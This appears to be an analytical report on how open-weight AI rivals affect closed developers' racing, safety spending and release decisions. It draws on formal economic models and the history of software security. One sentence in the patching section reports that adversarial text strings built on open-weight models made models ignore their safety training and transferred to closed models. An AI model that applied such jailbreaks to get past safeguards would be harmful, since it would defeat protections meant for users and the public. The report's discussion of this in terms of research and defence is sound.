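In these models, a rival is mostly a reason to hurry. But if a disaster would ruin every company, each may prefer to slow down as long as the others do too. Amodei wants companies to do this, and the "Pacing the Frontier" statement called for the tools to make it possible. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies interested only in profit would slow down without a government forcing them.

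Each company in the model can develop AI at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and sets a threshold below which AI is safe. When the more advanced company is above the threshold, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits, and the danger generally grows with how far above it the company is. Progress raises a company's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

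The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the safety threshold. It falls into one of three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race and cannot sustain a joint slowdown.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, keeping pace with safety is stable and permanent racing is not.

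A company that slows from full speed to g gives up growth in its profit worth (1 − g)α. If its rival slows as well, it gets (1 − g)β of this back, because the rival's progress then reduces its profit more slowly. There are two boundaries because it therefore takes less danger to make two companies slow together than to make one slow alone. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, the boundary is 0.5 for slowing together and 1 for slowing alone.

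When the companies cooperate and one is ahead, the follower keeps racing until it catches up. The leader races to a chosen distance (possibly zero) above the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety research or the follower reaches it. Once the companies are level and safety research has caught up, both advance at the speed of safety research. If safety research starts too far behind, the leader never pauses, because it would lose too much growth by waiting and would still be exposed to disaster.

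This stopping rule works because the leader expects the follower to slow down once it catches up. Fudenberg and Koh also calculated what happens if the follower never slows down, using an effective hazard of 0.9 with the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. A leader that slows until the follower catches up and then races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is only about 1.5%, but enough to make a company that cares only about profit keep racing.

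### Rivals and leaders with less to lose

Low profit does not change a company's behaviour in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If all of a company's profits fell by half, it would gain half as much from racing and lose half as much in a disaster, so it would make the same choice as before. Fudenberg and Koh do not consider an open follower, which may earn very little from its AI models. Extending their model to one requires some care, because low profit alone would not make the follower ignore the danger and keep racing.

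The follower's behaviour changes only if it gains something from racing that would survive a disaster. Cloud sales might be one such benefit. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that a release can establish a technical standard or turn a competitor's product into a cheap commodity, while outsiders suffer the harm from misuse. A cloud company could keep many of these benefits after an incident that led governments to shut down paid AI services, but none after a catastrophe that destroyed the whole industry. Such a catastrophe would end NVIDIA's chip sales to AI companies, even if NVIDIA had earned nothing from its own models.

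If the open follower does have enough outside benefits to race forever, the closed leader can no longer expect it to reciprocate, so the leader races in the middle region too. With the same example numbers, the danger needed to make the leader slow down rises from 0.5 to 1.

Slowing down would also achieve less. The danger depends on the more advanced company, so the leader's restraint reduces the danger only until the follower passes it. If the leader is ahead by six months of work at full speed and pauses completely, the follower catches up in six months. If the leader continues at half speed, the follower takes a year. The open-weight lag (the time open models take to match a closed one) therefore limits how much a closed developer can improve safety by slowing down on its own.

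This extension assumes that the open developer can keep advancing after it catches up. Some open developers may depend heavily on the leader, either copying its methods or training on its models' outputs (distillation). These developers would slow down soon after the leader did. The leader would lose much of its commercial advantage by pausing, but it would still control how far the technology advanced. One of the most important unknowns in this debate is therefore how much open developers could achieve without a closed model to learn from.

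A leader may not know whether its rival would ever stop. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models this uncertainty. Each company can stop permanently but might face a rival that never will. If the companies have too little trust in each other, every equilibrium ends with both racing until disaster. With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race forever. With high trust, two companies that are both willing to stop are unlikely to race forever. The trust they need can be low when the danger is extreme. In the paper's main numerical example, if each company could see immediately that the other had stopped, stopping first would be worthwhile given about a 5% chance that the rival would follow.

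An open rival can make the closed developer less cautious. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company continues as long as progress raises its profit at a faster percentage rate than the rate at which it risks losing everything. If we apply that reasoning to the customer in the LessWrong example and ignore costs, then with the open model at $6, the upgrade doubles revenue from $600 to $1,200, and the company would accept up to a 50% risk of losing all of it. If the open model reaches $9 on day 100, the upgrade triples revenue from $200 to $600, and the company would accept up to a 67% risk.

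The upgrade brings in less extra revenue after the open release, but the company would accept a greater risk of disaster to get it. An open release could therefore reduce both what a closed developer is willing to spend on its next model and how much safety it insists on. This result comes from combining the two models, and neither was built to show it. It also assumes that the company cares only about its own revenue and not about the other people a disaster would harm. Still, it is a good reason not to treat lower spending as proof that a developer is being more careful.

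### Why knowing more about rivals can help or harm

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1.5. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, the risk of disaster is 25%. It rises to 50% if each team knows only its own, and to about 52% if both know everything. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows its rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead. (At lower levels of enmity, knowing everything can be slightly safer than knowing only one's own capability, but knowing nothing is always safest.)

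*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a simulated race chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. They were also more likely to keep choosing it after both sides had done so. If companies behave like these participants, a closed developer that has been overtaken by an open model is more worrying than one whose lead has narrowed.

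In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, secrecy makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that develop new models internally and reveal them only after a delay of length L. If one company secretly races while its rival advances only as fast as safety research, it can build a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival finds out. A longer delay therefore makes secret racing more tempting. If the danger is low enough, the companies race whatever the delay. If it is moderate, a joint slowdown lasts only when the delay is short enough, and if it is high enough, they can cooperate despite any delay.

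The models' results differ because companies can use information differently in each. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their precautions only once. Information helps them work out how much safety they can sacrifice, but they cannot later reward a careful rival or respond to a reckless one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep choosing for as long as the game lasts, so each can slow down on the condition that the other does too, and they need information to check that this condition still holds.

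Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped racing does not always help companies stop together. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster information makes a company more willing to stop first, because its rival will notice sooner and may follow. But the company also loses less by racing on until the rival has clearly stopped. When trust is intermediate, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore break an agreement to stop together, and it may take a much larger improvement to make stopping worthwhile again.

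Anyone can test an openly released model, so a closed developer can measure its lead over that model quite accurately. It learns much less about what the open developer is training next, and the open developer learns nothing about the closed developer's unreleased models. If the open developer would slow down when the closed developer did, both would benefit from letting an outside evaluator inspect their internal models, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest for companies in general. If the open developer would keep racing regardless, there would be no cooperation to monitor, and the closed developer would mainly learn how small its lead had become. In *Racing to the Precipice*, that knowledge leads to fewer precautions.

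## Formal models of safety spending and of withholding a model

A developer can reduce risk without slowing down training. It can spend more on safety training, or it can withhold a finished model from some or all of the public. Several formal models of these two choices can be extended to include an open-weight rival.

### Who pays for safety training

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing client firms. A travel agency might use the provider's model as a chatbot, for example, and lose money when the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The companies act in four stages:

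1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each client bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each client decides how much extra safety training to pay for.
4. The clients compete with one another by choosing how much to produce.

Each company looks ahead, so the model is easiest to follow from the last stage backwards. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more and earns more. In the third stage, each client therefore adds safety training until another dollar of it would save less than a dollar. Suppose it reaches that point at 100 units. If the provider's training is worth 60 units to the client, the client adds the other 40. If the provider raises its contribution to 70, the client adds only 30. This saves the client money, but the product becomes safer only if the provider's contribution exceeds 100.

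In the second stage, the fee depends on how much the client gains from the model. With a subscription fee, the provider gets a share φ of that gain, where φ is the provider's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. In the first stage, the provider compares this share with the cost of the training.

Suppose one more unit of safety training would save each of ten clients $1, and φ is 0.5, so the provider can collect $5 of the $10 saved. If the unit costs $7, the provider will not buy it, even though the clients together would save more than that. The clients would be willing to cover the $2 shortfall, but each one bargains separately, after the provider has made its decision. The provider spends more on safety when it has more clients or more bargaining power.

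The clients tend to spend more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a client that cuts its costs takes some sales from its rivals. In Tsoy's formulas, if there are ten clients whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, a cost saving is worth four times as much to the client that makes it as to the industry as a whole. The spending is not necessarily wasteful for the public, because industry profit leaves out consumers, and even the paper's main measure of market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to them.

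Tsoy considers only ordinary errors that become steadily rarer with more training, not catastrophes. In Tsoy's formal model, the provider gains from safety only because accidents cost its clients money. The victim of a cyberattack does not pay the company whose AI model helped the attacker, so the formal model is of little use for understanding spending to prevent misuse.

Safety spending may also reduce the risk of catastrophe much less than slowing down would. In the assumed scenario of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, making every laboratory raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25% cuts that risk from 75% to about 54%. Advancing at a coordinated pace cuts it to about 4%.

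### What a free model does to the fee

As in the LessWrong example, a free model limits what the provider can charge, but here the client and the provider share the difference in value between the two models. Suppose the closed model is worth $100 a month to a client, after running costs, and φ is again 0.5. With no alternative, the client pays $50. If a free model would be worth $80 to the client, the closed model is worth only $20 more, so the fee falls to $10.

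Suppose that more safety training would make the closed model worth another $4 to the client. The fee would rise by $2 with or without the open model, from $10 to $12 with it and from $50 to $52 without it. The open model takes away most of the provider's income from this client but doesn't change its reward for extra safety training. Tsoy reaches this conclusion in an appendix on other kinds of market. The same holds with several closed providers, as long as clients find it costly to switch between them. Otherwise, the providers would compete until none made a profit.

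The appendix's formula for open models assumes that the free model is as good as the closed one was before safety training, so the provider can charge only for the extra safety. This result is more hopeful than the racing prediction, and it could apply to a business customer that mainly wants a dependable product.

But the result depends on the provider keeping its clients. In the model, the provider cuts its fee enough that none of them leave. Some real clients would leave anyway, perhaps to keep their data on their own machines. If four of the ten clients left, the provider would collect $3 for a unit of safety training instead of $5. The model also leaves out the cost of building the AI. A provider whose lower fees no longer covered that cost would eventually close and spend nothing on safety.

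A client that moves to an open model also gives up the provider's safety training, so it has to do nearly all of the safety work itself. If the provider had been supplying 60 of the 100 units of safety the client wanted, the client will now pay for almost all 100, and its product will be as safe as before. If the provider had been supplying 130 units, the client will stop at 100, and the public will be worse off because the product is less safe.

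### When rules shift the work

A closed developer can leave safety work to others even without an open rival. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards never reduce safety spending, though a very strict standard might drive the provider out of the market. By contrast, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak standard can make the final product less safe.

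In the paper's model, a generalist builds an AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. They agree how to split the revenue before either invests. In the simplest version, the revenue equals the product's final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it contributes. The table uses the regulations from two of the paper's examples and assumes an equal split.

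| Regulation | Generalist's contribution | Specialist's contribution | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Final product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and final product 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a floor of 0.49 on the final product, the generalist knows that the specialist must reach it whatever the generalist does, so the generalist does no safety work and still collects half the revenue. The specialist accepts this because a tiny profit is better than none. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split in which both companies get something, some weak floor on the specialist alone will backfire in this way. Floors on both companies can leave both better off, because each can then rely on the other to do its part.

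The two papers probably reach different conclusions because the bargain happens at different times in their models. In Tsoy's model, the provider bargains after it has invested, so it gets a lower fee if it leaves work to its clients. In the other model, the generalist settles its share before investment, so it loses much less by doing nothing.

Laufer and colleagues do not include an open rival, but one would limit how much work the generalist could leave to the specialist. If the specialist could earn 0.1 by adapting a free model instead, the generalist would have to contribute about 0.11 to keep the specialist. The final product would still reach only 0.49, so the free model would make the division of work fairer without making the product safer.

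Regulation can also affect whether a developer publishes its model. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation requirements. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, model a developer that chooses how open to be on a scale from 0 to 1. If its openness is below a threshold θ, it pays a penalty p, which represents the cost of the requirements that open models escape. The developer stays fully closed if

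p < θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁.

Here α₀ is the model's performance when the developer finishes it, and α₁ is its performance after a specialist has adapted it. δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, ε is its reputational gain from openness, and c is the cost of running the model for customers. With δ = 0.5, ε = 0.15, c = 0.01 and θ = 0.5, the developer stays closed for any penalty below 0.67 if performance is 1 both before and after adaptation. If performance is 5 at both stages, that threshold rises to 3.35.

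Exempting open models would therefore give weaker developers another reason to open theirs, while the strongest developers would pay the penalty and stay closed. This fits Habibi's finding that developers with bigger leads are less likely to release their models. Qiu and colleagues leave out safety risks and competition between developers, so their formal model cannot show whether an exemption would make developers less careful.

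### Whom withholding delays

The prediction of shifted responsibility depends on how soon people can get a similar model elsewhere. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, each group without the model eventually finds an adequate substitute. It might steal one, distil one, buy access through a middleman or download a rival's model. If substitutes arrive at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance that a group still has none after t years is exp(−λt). Immediate release would give the group a capability of q straight away. Compared with withholding, it therefore adds

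q·exp(−λt)

to the group's expected capability at time t.

For illustration, the paper assumes that sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year, and that defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, do so at a rate of 0.70. The average wait is then about 1.05 years for the adversaries and 1.43 years for the defenders. At one year, release adds 0.39q to the adversaries' expected capability and 0.50q to the defenders'. Opportunists, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, have almost no other way to obtain one, so release adds nearly q to their expected capability.

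With these numbers, withholding the model takes more capability from defenders than from sophisticated adversaries. That does not settle whether to release it, because opportunists gain the most from release and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. If the adversaries' rate were 0.2 and the defenders' 1.5, the comparison would reverse, and release would add 3.7 times as much capability for adversaries as for defenders. The paper's baseline also assumes that the model is slightly more useful for attack than for defence, which brings the two groups' figures closer together, at about 0.43 and 0.47.

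When a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. The next table adds a new open-weight route to the paper's rates and shows how much releasing the closed model would then add at one year. The two open-weight rates are invented.

| Group | No new open route | Average wait of two years for an open substitute | Average wait of six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.39q | 0.23q | 0.05q |
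| Defenders | 0.50q | 0.30q | 0.07q |
| Opportunists | about q | 0.61q | 0.14q |

The faster open developers catch up, the less a closed developer can achieve by withholding its model. In absolute terms, the effect of withholding shrinks most for opportunists, who had no other way to get the capability. Withholding also stops opportunists most effectively, so a closed developer loses much of its best reason to hold back. If an adequate open model is already available to everyone, λ is effectively infinite and withholding the closed model delays nobody.

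An open release comes out on one date for everybody, while the formula treats each group's wait as separate. Also, some people can download a model but lack the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for Kimi K3. Few opportunists own that many, though they may be able to buy access from a host.

The effect of withholding a model also depends on the open model's own safeguards. In the paper's illustrative figures, these prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though sophisticated users can remove them. If real safeguards worked that well, a closed developer that withheld its model would still keep a dangerous capability from many people, even after an open rival had released its own.

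### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also give a model to selected defenders before anyone else, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. This creates a defender-first window, a period in which they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the window is useful only if

T_P < min(T_S, τ).

T_P is the time defenders need to put protection in place, T_S is the time adversaries need to find a substitute, and τ is the date of public release. A defender who has found a flaw but not yet installed the fix has gained nothing. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ and adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, the probability of success is

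μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In the paper's illustrative example, defenders deploy protection at a rate of 2.5 a year, adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year, and a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. Adding an open-weight route with an average wait of six months raises the adversary rate to 2.95 and lowers the chance of success to 46%. Extending the window hardly helps, because the adversaries will probably have a substitute before it ends. Doubling the defenders' deployment rate would raise the chance to 63%. A developer that expects an open rival soon should therefore put more effort into helping defenders act quickly than into extending the window.

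*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the window in more detail. Attackers have to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work backwards from a published fix. Defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Because defenders have more steps, giving both sides a better model doesn't necessarily help the defenders. In the paper's simulation, as both sides moved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 per week, and the defenders' overall losses hardly changed. When only the defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers still had the older Claude Opus 4.6, the frequency fell to 0.26 and the defenders' losses fell by more than a quarter.

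In Landolt and colleagues' main example, the best window lasts 24 weeks, but this figure depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 12 weeks with one vulnerability to fix instead of two. A panel of five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, estimated how well each model could attack and defend. Landolt and colleagues could not find the cost of delay in public data, so they tried a range of values and found that the best window gets shorter as the cost rises.

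The formal model leaves out competition between laboratories and assumes that attackers get the new capability only when the laboratory releases it. If a rival releases an equally capable open model, defenders lose their head start even if the laboratory keeps waiting. Any further delay would cost the laboratory money without helping defenders, so it would not choose a window longer than the open-weight lag. Twenty-four weeks already falls within the four-to-seven-month lag that the UK AI Security Institute reported for cyber tasks in July 2026.

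### Private and public interests

The best choice for a developer may not be best for the public. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models a laboratory that maximises its profit minus the share of the harm it takes into account. Liability, reputation or conscience might increase that share, but it is usually well below the whole.

A developer that takes only part of the harm from its model into account can release the model too early. Suppose waiting one more month would prevent $30 million of harm and cost the developer $10 million in sales. If the developer counts only a fifth of the harm, it values the wait at $6 million, which is less than the lost sales, and releases the model. It can also publish weights too readily when it benefits from wide adoption and misuse harms other people.

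The same indifference can make a developer too restrictive. Selling access brings in subscriptions, usage data, and customers who find it hard to leave, even when the restrictions no longer delay any attacker. Suppose publishing an older model's weights would reduce harm by $20 million, because defenders would gain more than attackers, but would cost the developer $15 million in subscriptions. A developer that counts only a fifth of the harm values that reduction at $4 million, so it keeps the weights private. The public would have preferred release, since customers would have kept most of the $15 million.

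Open rivals reduce this second problem, because they leave a developer with less subscription income to protect. They could make early release either more or less likely. If there is an even chance that an equally capable open model is already out, waiting a month prevents only $15 million of expected harm, of which the developer counts $3 million. But weaker open models may already have lowered the price of the developer's product. If they have cut the cost of waiting from $10 million to $2 million, the developer will now wait, because that is less than the $3 million of harm it counts. It will be most tempted to release early if it still earns a large rent but expects to lose it soon.

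### What nobody has measured

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists six quantities that a real decision would require and that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated adversaries need to find an adequate substitute by any route
- how long defenders need, and what it costs them
- how long defenders take to turn access into working protection
- how many attackers would act only if a model were publicly available, and how much harm they would do
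- how much more protection results when many people can work on defence, and how the cost of attack compares with the cost of defence
- how often a closed developer's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own machines.

These gaps are large enough to change which policy comes out best. The paper compares controlled access, a defender-first window, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. It tests them on 2,048 combinations of assumed values, and each policy is best in some of them. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of the combinations when the values stay within narrow ranges and in 32.3% when the ranges are wide. These percentages reflect the assumptions tested and are not probabilities that a policy is right.

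The fourth quantity is probably the most important for a closed developer facing an open rival, because withholding a model does the most to stop people who have no other route. It is also very hard to observe because it concerns attacks that people did not attempt. Researchers can measure the open-weight lag much more easily by giving open and closed models the same tests. The lag shows when a comparable model became available, but not how soon a particular attacker or defender could use it.

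## Software history: did open rivals make closed products safer?

Security is the closest parallel to AI safety in the history of software. It costs money and delays products, and customers find it hard to judge before they buy. In the early 2000s, Microsoft's web server and browser both had serious security problems, and each faced an open-source rival. Both became safer, but competition from the rivals was only part of the reason.

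### Web servers after the worms of 2001

A web server is the program that sends a website's pages to its visitors. Microsoft's was called IIS and came with the server editions of Windows. Its main rival was Apache, a free open-source program that already ran more than half of all websites, according to the research firm Netcraft.

In July 2001 Code Red, a worm (a program that spreads by itself between computers), infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours through a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had published a fix a month earlier, but many administrators had not installed it. A second worm, Nimda, began to spread on 18 September. It used flaws in IIS as well as infected emails and web pages, according to an alert on Bugtraq, a mailing list for security researchers.

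The next day, the consultancy Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to look into alternatives to IIS immediately. Its analyst John Pescatore named Apache and iPlanet, a commercial server from Sun and Netscape, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001). He acknowledged that these products had suffered breaches too, but said IIS needed patches "almost weekly" and that installing them all made it more expensive to own.

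Customers could act on this advice. By 1 October 2001, the Toronto firm Starnix was selling help with moving from IIS to Apache, according to its announcement, *Toronto Firm Eases Web-Security Migration*. One insurer was already charging IIS users up to 15% more, according to eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*. It had decided to do so before Code Red appeared.

Microsoft responded in October with a programme of free security tools and support. On 15 January 2002 its chairman, Bill Gates, sent every employee a memo titled "Trustworthy Computing", which The Register published in full. He wrote that when the company had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". Microsoft planned to take 7,000 programmers off development that February for security training, according to the New York Times, as cited in USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S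 (1/15/2002)*.

Many people doubted that much would change. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, noted that this was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it had a better chance because it came from the top. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) proposed judging the company by its actions rather than its promises. Windows Server 2003 no longer installed IIS by default, but two more worms, Slammer and Blaster, spread through other Microsoft products in 2003. Ten years after the memo, experts inside and outside the company told Silicon UK that Windows had become harder to break into (*Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing*).

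Apache was only one of several possible reasons for the change. An analyst quoted in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) said customers had been complaining loudly for years. *Gates* (Fisher, 2002) connected the memo to the coming launch of .NET, a set of programming tools for which Microsoft needed a better reputation. The memo also covered desktop software, where free rivals had very few users. If Microsoft had mainly feared losing customers to Apache, it would probably have concentrated on its server software.

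The threat of customers leaving probably did strengthen the case for spending on security, because Gartner's advice would have meant little if customers had had no good alternative. But that alternative did not have to be open or free. Gartner also recommended iPlanet, which was a closed product.

### Internet Explorer before and after Firefox

Microsoft released version 6 of its Internet Explorer browser in August 2001. The browser had already beaten Netscape, and its market share rose above 90%. The next major version came five years later. In 2003 Microsoft said it would stop releasing the browser separately and include new versions only in new editions of Windows.

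Security got worse in the meantime. In June 2004 attackers broke into websites running IIS and used them to infect visitors' computers through flaws in Internet Explorer. The US government's computer emergency team suggested switching to another browser as one precaution.

Mozilla, a nonprofit that grew out of Netscape's open-source project, released Firefox 1.0 on 9 November 2004. People downloaded it about 25 million times in its first 100 days. On 15 February 2005, Bill Gates announced that Microsoft would, after all, make a new Internet Explorer for people who already had Windows XP. Internet Explorer 7 came out in October 2006. It warned users about websites that imitated banks to steal passwords, and it blocked most ActiveX controls (small programs that websites could run on a visitor's computer) until the user allowed them. It also added tabs, which Firefox already had.

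Some of the security work began before Firefox 1.0. In August 2004, a large update to Windows XP tightened Internet Explorer's security and turned on the system's firewall. The next edition of Windows was also late, so without a separate release, XP users would have had to wait until 2007 for a new browser. Microsoft said it made the separate release because customers wanted more security and didn't want to wait for it.

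Even so, the evidence that an open rival had an influence is stronger for browsers than for web servers. Microsoft reversed a specific decision three months after Firefox came out, when Internet Explorer had no other large competitor on Windows. Firefox probably led Microsoft to release Internet Explorer 7 sooner, but the attacks and the earlier security campaign had more influence on its protections.

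Internet Explorer was free, so Firefox could not undercut its price, and Microsoft had to compete on quality. Internet Explorer also had a near-monopoly when Firefox launched. Closed AI developers charge for their models and already compete with one another, so another rival may affect them differently.

### Does another rival speed up repairs?

Economists often measure a software company's security effort by its patching time, the number of days between learning about a flaw and releasing a fix. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied flaws shared by several companies' products. They found that companies patched faster when a flaw also affected direct rivals, and when it also affected companies in other markets.

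Their earlier workshop paper, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), estimated larger effects from two separate mechanisms. Competition for customers brought a patch forward by an estimated 52 days on average. The threat of disclosure brought it forward by another 24 days, because the first company to publish a fix also reveals the flaw to people who might attack the others. These figures come from the preliminary version and are based on software from the early 2000s, so they are a rough guide at best.

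Closed AI developers face a similar disclosure threat. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to develop strings of text that made models ignore their safety training, and some of the strings also worked on closed models. A closed developer may therefore have to fix its own safeguards after someone finds a weakness in an open model, whether or not that model competes for its customers.

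Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, studied browsers and reached a less favourable conclusion about competition. In Jo's formal model, browsers are free, each user brings in advertising money, and users who are willing to switch divide themselves among browsers according to how secure each one is. Each publisher then chooses a security level of

s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ].

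Here n is the number of publishers, B is the share of all users who would never switch, a is the revenue from serving the whole market, and φ determines how expensive security is. In the table, a/φ is 1.

| Number of publishers | Security level if everyone might switch | Security level if half would never switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
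| 8 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

A monopolist spends nothing on security because its users have no alternative. The first rival makes security worth paying for, but each additional rival reduces what every publisher gains from it. The second row fits what happened when Firefox challenged Internet Explorer. The lower rows suggest that a new open rival could lead closed companies to spend less on security if they already have several competitors.

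Jo tested this on 586 browser flaws that publishers fixed between 2007 and 2016, taking about 100 days on average. Publishers released patches about five days sooner when the market had one fewer browser. But publishers with at least 40% of the market were slower when they had one fewer rival. They took about 21% longer in one of Jo's two kinds of regression. The other kind also showed a delay, but too imprecisely to rule out chance. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) found the same general pattern in data from 2009 to 2018.

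This evidence is limited because three quarters of the flaws in the 2017 paper were in Internet Explorer, and the number of browsers varied only between four and eight. A change in Microsoft's internal procedures could therefore look like an effect of competition. Patching time also doesn't measure the care that programmers take before release, which matters more for a model whose weights the developer cannot recall.

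Jo also found that publishers patched about 49 days sooner when researchers disclosed a flaw on schedule. This effect looks much larger than that of competition, but part of it is probably an artefact. The programmes that supplied the data often disclosed a flaw once a patch was available, so fast patching could have caused early disclosure as well as resulted from it. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) provide better evidence that disclosure speeds up patching. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, they found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

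They also found that open-source vendors patched faster than closed ones. Jo likewise found that Mozilla fixed flaws about 25 days sooner than Microsoft, after adjusting for severity and other differences. But *Is open source security a myth* (2011) compared 17 widely used open and closed packages and found no significant difference in patching. The sample was small and varied, so a few unusually careful or careless vendors could easily change the result. Faster patching by open-source vendors would benefit their own users, but it wouldn't show that closed companies speed up in response.

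### Why a free rival need not win

Microsoft could also keep customers by charging less. *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) uses competition between Windows and Linux, a free operating system, to explain how a paid product can survive indefinitely beside a free one.

In the model, new customers arrive continuously and choose either Windows or Linux. Each system becomes more valuable as more people use it, because users report faults and other companies write programs for it. Linux improves more with each new user than Windows does. As in the LessWrong model, the difference in value between the two systems caps the price of Windows.

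Suppose the keenest new customer values Windows at $100 and Linux, which is free, at $60, and that both values fall steadily to zero for the least interested. Out of every 100 new customers, 50 would buy Windows at $20, bringing in $1,000. At $10, 75 would buy it, bringing in $750. A company interested only in today's profit would charge $20. But a patient company might give up the $250, because having 25 more people using Windows and 25 fewer using Linux would let it charge more later.

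If Microsoft ignored the future, Linux would eventually replace Windows in this model. If it plans ahead, Windows can keep its lead however quickly Linux learns from its users. It needs past sales to go on adding value for long enough. Formally, Microsoft can stay in the market if

y₀ < 1/δ.

In this condition, δ is the rate at which past sales stop mattering, and y₀ is the lead in users, with each Linux user given extra weight, at which customers value the two systems equally. If past sales lose their effect at a rate of 25% a year, 1/δ is 4. Microsoft could then accumulate at most four years' worth of new customers, even by giving Windows away, so Windows survives if it needs a smaller lead than that.

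Closed AI developers have less of this protection. Many business customers can switch models with modest changes to their software, so past sales do less to keep them. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat also note that Microsoft would be more likely to have to leave the market if development had a fixed cost in every period. Frontier training runs are a cost of this kind.

The model of competition between Microsoft and Linux does not include security. Microsoft responds to Linux by cutting its price, and its profit falls, but nothing makes its software safer. A closed AI developer could respond similarly to an open model. If its customers stayed, it might have the same reason to invest in safety, as in Tsoy's model of AI providers and their clients, but it would have less money to do so.

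### Free components inside closed products

Closed companies also build free software into their own products, so they depend on other people's security work. Three failures show how little many of these companies had contributed to that work beforehand.

OpenSSL is a code library that other programs use to encrypt internet traffic. In April 2014 researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon revealed a flaw in it called Heartbleed. An attacker could use the flaw to read small pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. The flaw had been in OpenSSL for two years, and Netcraft estimated that about half a million secure websites had it.

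The OpenSSL project had one full-time employee and typically received about $2,000 a year in donations, plus some income from consulting. Within three weeks after the Heartbleed bug was announced, the Linux Foundation set up a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit. Google also began to maintain its own version of the library to suit its own needs and rely less on others.

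The companies had reason to leave the work to someone else. If an audit costs $1 million and saves each of 20 companies $200,000, it is worth $4 million to them together, but none of them gains by paying for it alone. Heartbleed made the danger obvious and gave them a chance to agree to share the cost.

Better funding for OpenSSL did not protect other projects. In December 2021 the public learned of Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which Java programs use to keep records of what they do. An attacker could take over a vulnerable server by getting it to record a particular line of text, sometimes by typing it into a chat box. Volunteers maintained Log4j, and some of the world's largest companies used it. In May 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and three other companies pledged more than $30 million for open-source security.

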